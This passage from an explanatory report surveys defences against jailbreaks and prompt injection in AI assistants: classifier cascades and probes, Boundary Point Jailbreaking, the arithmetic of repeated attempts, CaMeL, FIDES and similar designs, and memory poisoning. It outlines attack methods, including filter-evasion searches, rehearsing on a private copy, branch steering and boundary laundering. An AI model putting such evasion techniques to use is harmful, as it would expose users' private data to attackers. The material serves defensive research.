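Anthropic's successor system uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the question that led to it. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request for a code. People who attacked both designs found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than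 the older pair.

### Cheap checks that call in stronger ones

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for filtering by putting a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the large one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

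*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂.

In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore about 0.43 times that of running the large classifier on everything.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which scores harmfulness using activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

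The probe and the large classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so when the probe flags content, the system runs the large classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
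| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system would refuse about 500 of every million ordinary queries. Some of the refused queries may be real attacks, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic, far below the 1% used in many of the previous section's calculations.

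The gain in robustness is less certain than the cost saving. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and target questions also changed between some of the tests. In about 1,700 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final version. Nobody in the paid programme found one against the version with a small and a large classifier either. Experts outside the programme did find one against that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

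The theorem of Ball and colleagues on fast filters also doesn't apply to probes, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It therefore leaves open whether a probe can work well while using little compute.

These results do not carry over directly to the email assistant. Few ordinary users ask how to purify nerve agents, so a filter can block the whole subject and inconvenience very few people. Blocking all emails about where to send documents would inconvenience many users. The stranger also needs only one email to succeed, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on many questions.

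### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best-protected models now take longer and more sophisticated attacks to break for some kinds of malicious request, with a 40-fold difference in expert effort. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at UK AISI published an attack that automates much of that effort.

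Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an attack program whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each query. It found universal jailbreaks that get questions about biological weapons past two commercial filters.

| Filter | Queries | Cost | Average score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up prompting |
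| OpenAI's input classifier, protecting GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contains. The averages leave out queries that got no answer. Both scores were zero without the attack. Davies and colleagues overcame the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found, so the automated part of the attack only had to get past the filters.

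Most attackers could not easily repeat this attack. Davies and colleagues needed months to develop the method and left some details out of the paper. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's summary for a wider audience, says that a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The test on Claude took place in November 2025, before Anthropic tried its probe-based system on live traffic that December. In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic found that probes may be harder to attack this way.

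The researchers worked from accounts exempt from bans, so their costs don't include replacing banned accounts. Each query against Claude cost about a twentieth of a cent, too little to deter anyone, but the search also raised many flags. If only one query in ten had raised a flag, and the company had suspended every account at its fifth flag, the attacker would have gone through 13,200 accounts.

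Davies and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on judging one interaction at a time and need monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many. Adding more filters in sequence won't necessarily solve the problem. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) defeated the layers of an open-source system one after another and got harmful answers to 71% of a set of dangerous requests.

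### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a filter blocks each attempt with probability *b*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − *b*ⁿ.

If the filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the developer suspends each account at its fifth flag, the attacker gets at most five failed attempts per account, and the chance of success per account is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). An attacker with 20 accounts can make up to 100 failed attempts and has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

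| Attacker's resources | Failed attempts allowed | Chance of success if the filter blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, no suspension | 300 | 95% | 26% |
| One account, suspended at the fifth flag | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 such accounts | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 60 such accounts | 300 | 95% | 26% |

Suspending accounts forces the attacker to keep getting new ones as well as sending more messages. This works better when accounts are hard to get and the developer can tell that several belong to the same person. An email address takes a minute to create, but a verified payment card for each account is harder to get. A developer that compares messages across accounts could notice 20 new users sending variations of one text.

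Suspending accounts also affects legitimate users. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of their messages, someone who sends 10,000 messages will get five false flags on average. Suspending accounts after five flags in total would therefore lock out more than half of such users. False flags probably also concentrate on certain people, such as biology teachers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suspending an account only after five flags in one day would spare nearly all of these users, but an attacker could fail four times a day and reach 300 attempts in 75 days.

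When a prompt injection email sets off the filter, suspending the account that received it would punish the victim, and the attacker can easily replace a blocked sender address. Monitoring is more useful if the attacker first tests emails on their own account with the same product. An account that receives hundreds of slightly different emails about forwarding tax documents, most of them flagged, looks quite unlike an ordinary user's.

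### How repeated attempts turn out in practice

Real attempts are not independent. Some developers now report success rates for repeated attempts in system cards, their published reports on a model's tests, so readers can compare the formula with measurements.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a graphical interface and has no additional safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two newer models. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts.

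| Model | ASR at one attempt | Attempts | ASR if attempts were independent | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap is much wider at 100 attempts than at ten. A likely reason is that the first figure averages over easy and difficult cases. Attackers soon succeed in the easy ones, and further attempts achieve little in the others. But attackers who learn from their failures, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, can do better than the formula predicts.

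An attacker's success also depends on the setting. All 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. The attack success rate at 200 attempts against the agent with a graphical interface was 78.6% without additional safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

Of the models Anthropic compared in July 2026, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that browse the web. This is a strong result, but a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios about 5% of the time. The result also depends on how capable the attackers were.

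OpenAI has tested its models with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August 2026 update that gives success rates per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks written directly by a user succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and attacks hidden in material the model received through a tool succeeded 3.77%. On the second measure, which is the relevant one for an email assistant, two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

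These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the attackers and scenarios differ. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer series of actions. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it concerns jailbreaks rather than injected emails.

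To prevent misuse for cyberattacks, OpenAI combines its models' refusals with separate classifiers and with later analysis meant to find and stop attackers. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

### Giving the attacker less to learn from

A developer can hide the filter's score and return only a verdict, which forces the attacker to send more queries. The experiments with Boundary Point Jailbreaking and *PISmith* show that this doesn't stop a persistent attacker, but it gives account-level monitoring more to detect. Without such monitoring, the extra queries may cost only a few hundred dollars.

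In a system with several layers, the developer can also hide which layer blocked a message. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API revealed this, and that attackers could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike. They also suggest running every layer even after one flags a message, because a faster refusal can reveal which layer blocked it. This uses extra computing power on messages the system will refuse anyway.

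Defenders can also randomise the filter, so that an attacker can't be sure whether a change in wording helped. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that choosing at random between two similar classifiers may make the system more robust, even though an attacker could beat either one alone. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on filters with a large random element.

Using two classifiers has a limited benefit, however. If each classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, any text passes always, never or half of the time. An attacker can tell these cases apart by submitting each text ten times, because a text that passes half of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of getting the same verdict on all ten tries. This would make the search at most about ten times as long. At the prices in Davies and colleagues' test, the bill would rise from $330 to $3,300, though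 the attacker would also raise far more flags.

Randomness also gives little protection once the attacker has a text that beats one of the two classifiers. Such a text passes half the time, so an attacker who can fail five times before suspension has a 97% chance of success. An attacker can also adapt to the randomness, as Carlini and Wagner did with a randomised image detector.

### Training on new attacks

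Developers can also generate attacks during training and teach the filter to catch them. Anthropic did this for the Constitutional Classifiers. Its preliminary analysis suggests that training a classifier on texts from Boundary Point Jailbreaking helps it catch other texts produced by the same method.

Training the filter on attacks stops the ones that take the least effort, but it may protect only against attacks similar to those in training, as in the study that Damianakis and Psounis cite. An attacker can also run the search again on the improved filter. UK AISI therefore expects Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which is a general method rather than a single flaw that a developer could fix, to be difficult to defend against with better classifiers alone. Training on attacks that resemble routine office emails would also teach the filter to block legitimate emails of the same kind.

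Rapid retraining starts from attacks that people have used. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard. It proposes detecting working jailbreaks quickly and training the model to resist them. The talk includes no measurements. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters are an encouraging precedent, but they also depended on the defender being faster than the attacker.

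How much speed matters is easy to work out. Suppose the developer takes *D* days to notice an attack and retrain, and the attacker then takes *S* days to find a new one. The attacker has a working attack for a share

*D* / (*D* + *S*)

of the time. If the developer takes a week and the attacker takes a day, the share is 88%. A developer who also takes only a day reduces it to 50%. If the attacker prepares the next attack while the current one still works, retraining creates no gap at all.

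Retraining also requires the developer to notice the attack. Thousands of people receiving the same spam will report it, but an email written for a single victim may go unnoticed. If an agent has memory, a poisoned note can also enter the store before the retraining, and the improved filter won't remove it unless the developer runs the filter on stored notes too.

### Rehearsing on a private copy

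All of these measures work less well if the attacker can test attacks elsewhere first. An attacker with a copy of the filter can read its scores directly and test as many texts as the hardware allows without being flagged. If the developer randomises between two filters, the attacker can search for a text that gets past both. The developer may have no chance to retrain until the attacker uses the finished attack.

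The attacker's copy of the system doesn't have to be exact. McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks on a substitute system, built from a different open model with much simpler instructions, and then used them on their strongest set of filters. They got harmful answers to 33% of the requests, compared with 71% when they attacked the target directly, but needed only 40 attempts per request on the target. Developing the attack took 15 hours of GPU time instead of 507, partly because they could see the substitute's scores.

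The 33% slightly overstates what a complete outsider could do. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best of their prepared attacks by testing them on the target's individual filters. They believe an attacker could make the same choice by testing on the whole system, which would take more attempts.

They advise developers to keep filters and closely related versions private, which means not offering the same filter as a separate moderation service. Training on private data also helps because it makes the filter differ more from any substitute an attacker might use. A probe may be even harder to copy because it works only with the activations of the model it protects, which an outsider can't reproduce if the model is proprietary.

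A small company that builds an email assistant from a public model and a public filter such as PromptGuard has none of this protection. An attacker can download both, run the search on their own computer, and send the user a single email that already passes the filter.

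## Restricting what untrusted content can cause

If attackers can test emails against a company's filter, the company may do better to assume that a malicious email will get through and to limit what it can cause once a model has read it. Several designs do this with information-flow control, which enforces rules outside the model and doesn't depend on judging whether a text is malicious.

### One model plans and another reads

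*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted data. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between them. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the program stores it under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the program display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

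Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes the stranger's email. The privileged model plans to fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise it and display the result. The quarantined model may well follow the email's instruction to copy financial messages to an outside address, but it can only write text, and the plan has no step that sends mail.

The protection is weaker when the user's request involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a tax return to the accountant, using the address in the latest email about tax. If that email comes from the stranger, the quarantined model extracts the stranger's address and the program sends the return there. The plan is what the user asked for, but the stranger has supplied one of its values, the address.

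### CaMeL on the tax email

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels and policies, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe. With the tax request, it would work like this:

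1. *Planning.* The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the tax return, find the latest email about tax, have the quarantined model extract an address from it, and send the return to that address.
2. *Labelling.* CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, labels each value as it arrives. The labels, called capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it. The tax return comes from the user's files, and the user and the accountant may read it. The email comes from an outside sender.
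3. *Extraction.* The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as coming from an outside email too, because it derives from one.
4. *Checking.* Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs the policy for the mail tool. This is an ordinary function that receives the recipient, the attachment and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here it allows an address only if the user typed it or has put it on a list of trusted contacts.

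The stranger's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter either blocks the return or prompts the user for approval before sending it. It would do the same if the accountant had written from a new address.

### Why rewording the email does not help

An ordinary agent chooses its tool calls after reading both the user's request *u* and the email *x*, so the calls depend on both:

calls = *A*(*u*, *x*).

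CaMeL generates its plan from the request alone, *P*(*u*), so the plan is the same for every email a stranger could write. The policy's decision depends on the address and its label. The interpreter assigns the label by tracking data through the program, without analyzing what any text means, so a polite note about office procedure gets the same label as a blunt command.

An adaptive search therefore has no filter score to lower. The policy will still block the address even if the attacker sends a thousand versions of the attack or reads the full description of the design. Willison contrasts this with filters that catch 99% of attacks. He considers 99% a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

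The email can still affect the values the program uses. If the program branches, the email may also affect which branch runs. It can't add a step to the program or put a value where the policy forbids it.

### FIDES and the rules for combining labels

Dorothy Denning described the mathematics of information-flow control in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

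Each piece of data has a label *ℓ* with two parts, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is

*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*),

where ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that respects both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read both originals may read the result. If the user and the accountant may read the tax return, and the user and an employer may read a pay review, only the user may read a letter that draws on both.

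FIDES checks these labels against two main policies:

- *Trusted action:* the agent may take a consequential action only if the planning model chose it with no untrusted text in its context.
- *Permitted flow:* the agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

A developer can require either policy or both. The permitted-flow policy alone lets the stranger trigger an email, but not one that reveals the tax return to anyone outside *S*. The trusted-action policy alone stops the stranger from triggering the email, but lets the user send private files to anyone.

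CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. If the planning model reads the variable's contents, its context counts as untrusted, and the trusted-action policy then blocks consequential actions.

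Some tasks need only a small amount of information from the hidden text. If the user wants the assistant to create a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planning model needs only a yes-or-no answer about each email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to "yes" or "no" and let the planning model read that answer. An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little to contain an instruction. A stranger's email can still change a "no" to a "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature's effect on security or usefulness in their experiments.

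### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues combined AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and an office workspace with email, with 36 attacker goals. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of user tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
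|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The test used a single fixed attack template, which would be weak evidence that a filter works. This matters less here because the zero counts of successful injections follow from the rules, as long as the labels are right and the software enforces the rules. With the policies switched off, FIDES let 21 injections through because the planning model could open the hidden variables and continue.

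AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them. Some were blocked calls that the benchmark had wrongly scored as successes, but others were actions the policies allowed, or attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The resulting count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but an email could still do other kinds of harm.

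With GPT-4o, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, especially in banking. A better planning model recovers part of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The gap also narrows under attack. In the workspace setting, FIDES with policies completed 64% of user tasks and the unprotected agent completed 63%.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's results on the same benchmark as close to a complete defence, with task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks from defences of this kind at up to 30%. The designs also use more time and tokens, since each call to the quarantined model adds a step. Part of this overhead may be recoverable, because the quarantined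 model's task is easier and the model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the restricted agents. The tests fail these agents whenever a policy blocks a call, but let the unprotected agent make any call without approval. Many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action, because their developers don't trust them to resist injections. An agent with labels needs approval only for calls that its policies can't clear.

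Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent would need. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the policies and current labels so it can look for a plan the policies allow. These are their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The last column covers only the tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed in total |
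|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asking before each consequential action | 24% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50% | 19 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59% | 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and FIDES 37, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent from the user's task in 15% to 61% of test cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. These tasks suited PRUDENTIA because the user only wanted the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read other users' text to decide what to do next.

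These designs make tasks that depend on untrusted text difficult or impossible. Examples include "pay the bill in this file" and, if other people can add to the list, "do whatever is due today on my to-do list". Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks in this category.

PRUDENTIA can handle some of them by asking the user to *endorse* a text, which means declaring it trustworthy. If an emailed to-do list has ten items, the user can endorse the list once instead of giving ten separate approvals, but then loses those ten chances to notice that an item came from an attacker.

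### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably safe. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and designing them so that untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action after the agent reads it. They describe six ways to do this.

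| Pattern | What it forbids | What the agent can't do | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning the results of actions to the model | Reason about what it found, or act outside a fixed list | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | Adding actions after reading data | Choose its next step from what it finds | The contents of planned actions |
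| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how a model processes another | Combine documents freely | The result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted data to the planner | Follow instructions in an email | The values the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | Leaving a program written in advance | Handle situations the program doesn't cover | The contents of planned actions |
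| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt after the agent has acted on it | Tailor the reply to the prompt's wording | The action chosen before the prompt is gone |

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model with no dangerous tools and accepts only a restricted answer. For example, a user might ask the assistant to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another part of the system gathers the matches. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

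Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would rarely limit an email and calendar assistant, because an email should seldom determine which actions the assistant takes. The 5% figure for workspace tasks supports this view, though banking agents would lose much more.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for developers that requires no special planner. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

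- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The stranger's attack needs all three. A developer can block it by limiting the email assistant to mail from trusted senders, but the assistant then can't summarise mail from anyone new. The developer can also remove the private data, for instance by confining the agent to a test environment, but an email assistant is of little use without the user's mailbox. The third option is to let the assistant read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This is close to the policy in the CaMeL example.

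The rule is easier to apply than CaMeL or FIDES, but coarser. It treats the whole session as exposed once the agent has read one untrusted email, whereas CaMeL tracks which values came from that email. An agent that needs all three properties can start a new session with an empty context, but its stored notes may carry untrusted text into that session unless they keep their labels. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

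### False content in permitted places

None of these designs makes the quarantined model resistant to injection. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the stranger's email can make the summary false or, in an example from Costa and colleagues, empty. The plan still runs as intended and violates no policy. A user who reads in the summary that the accountant has moved to a new address may then type that address into the next request, and the system will treat the attacker's address as trusted.

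The same problem affects messages to other people. A policy for sending mail often requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body, because otherwise the assistant could not forward or summarise anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to send the user's coworkers instructions, or a further prompt injection, under the user's name. They also describe a reply to the attacker that carries confidential data in characters the user can't see. Labels recording who may read the data should stop such a reply if the system computes them correctly. The labels would not stop the false message to a coworker, since it contains nothing secret.

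An assistant can leak private information through its choice of actions, even when the content it sends reveals nothing. If it emails one person when a salary is above a certain level and another person when it is below, anyone who can see which email was sent learns something about the salary. Garby (2026) notes in *The LLMbda Calculus* that FIDES deliberately doesn't track this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing it would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

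### Choosing the wrong branch

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with many branches, because they can't know in advance which window or error message will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and identifies an attack called *branch steering*. The attacker places a fake button or similar cue on a page, which causes the model that reads the screen to misreport the situation. The agent then follows a branch that was already in its plan for other circumstances but is dangerous in this one.

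COBRA, a defence from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the requests an agent makes to websites and tools. With an approved map of a site, it can distinguish between operations on that site, which a list of permitted sites can't do. The paper leaves open how such a system could check the meaning of free text or detect the harmful effect of a correctly formed request.

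### Agents that call other agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that agents protected by CaMeL can be insecure when they work together. In their example, the user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

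The database agent and the coordinator follow their original plans, because neither planner reads the data. But the coordinator writes the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the planted instruction as trusted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They ran CaMeL without policies on individual tool calls. A fixed list of recipients would have helped, but a policy that accepts any address in the user's request would not, because the attacker's address now appears to come from the user.

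Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels so that the data keeps its label when it reaches the next agent. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The low rate with CaMeL on each agent suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom use this route, and an attacker who aimed for it would probably do better. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

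### Policies that permit too much

The guarantees depend on policies and labels that people must write and maintain, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation of CaMeL. A mail server will accept any message from an assistant that holds the user's password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent has authority to take. If the policy for the mail tool trusts every address at the user's company, an attacker can get around it by hijacking one account there.

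Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but warn that this would dilute the guarantees. The attacker's wording would matter again, because an email that fooled the classifier would then be allowed to influence actions.

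A policy that examines one call at a time also can't express some rules, such as a security team's requirement that every open incident ticket be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, an example from Nikolaou and colleagues. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite-state machine and checks such rules on every possible path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

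A correct policy can still allow an unwise action. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted FIDES to change a password if a recent payment looked suspicious. The agent changed it because one payment was large, without reading what the payment was for. The policies allowed this because the amount counted as trusted data.

### Users who approve everything

When a policy doesn't automatically allow an action, the user usually decides whether to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that the user would review the request and stop an attack. But they also describe *confirmation fatigue*, in which people who see many requests start approving them without much thought. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

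Wording matters again here because the attacker now has to persuade a person. The stranger can register an address that differs from the accountant's by one letter and send the email in the week before the tax deadline. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that messages are much harder to review through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen.

Asking users for approval less often should help, which is the argument for PRUDENTIA's approach. The request can also show the labels, which the attacker can't change. For example, "This address comes from an email by an unknown sender" gives the user a reason to check the address, unlike "Send this email?" Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work, so it is unknown how many attacks users would catch with them.

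### When the user is the attacker

These designs protect the user's request from everyone else's text, so they do little against jailbreaks, where the request itself is the attack. CaMeL's plan *P*(*u*) is safe from a hostile email *x*, but in a jailbreak the attacker chooses *u*. Everything in the request is labeled trusted, so the attack satisfies the trusted-action policy from the start. Kolluri and colleagues state that jailbreaks are outside the scope of PRUDENTIA, FIDES and CaMeL.

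A written answer can also be harmful by itself. If someone asks for instructions for making a weapon, the answer involves no tool call for a policy to check and no private data to leak. FIDES normally treats replies to the user as inconsequential and doesn't check them. Deciding whether to give the answer requires judging its content, which is what filters such as the Constitutional Classifiers are for.

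Restrictions can still help when a hostile user wants the agent to *do* something. If a shop's chatbot requires customers to log in and can open only the logged-in customer's orders, it can't cancel another person's order, whatever the user writes. With context minimisation, a car dealer's chatbot can turn the customer's message into a database query and discard the message before writing a reply, so a demand for a huge discount no longer affects the quote.

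A trustworthy user can also unknowingly paste hostile text from a web page into the request. Unless the application labels the pasted text separately, CaMeL's planner will treat it as the user's own words.

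## Memory designs that do not depend on recognising poison

When an assistant protected by FIDES reads the stranger's email on Monday, FIDES labels the email untrusted, and the assistant saves a note about it. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on a defence for agent memory, points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so the label is gone when the assistant retrieves the note on Friday. To protect Friday's session, the system has to store the label with the note.

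Agents may also give more weight to their memories than to the emails they read, because they usually load memories into the system prompt. Developers put their own instructions in this part of the input and train models to give it more weight than tool output. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that a poisoned note therefore gets past defences designed for untrusted tool output.

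### How a note loses its source

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses the word *laundering* for any step that hides an untrusted origin, and describes three kinds:

- *Summarising:* the agent rewrites a web page or email in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own.
- *Echoing:* a trusted tool returns text that an attacker wrote, so the text appears to come from the tool.
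- *Faking agreement:* the attacker plants several records that support one another, so a claim seems to have independent confirmation.

Summarising can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

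Comparing texts won't reliably show where a note in memory came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, cites work showing that unsafe influence can survive a complete change of wording. A check at retrieval or before an action may therefore come too late to identify the source. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, quotes a survey on memory security as concluding that defences "cannot be retrofitted at retrieval or execution time alone".

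### What existing systems lack

The survey on memory security sets out five requirements for a memory system.

| Requirement | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Identify the source of every record and confirm that this source had permission to cause the write |
| Provenance | Trace every record back to its origin through any summaries and merges |
| Scoped retrieval | Return only records that the person asking may use |
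| Rollback | Restore an earlier state without bringing back content that somebody has since deleted |
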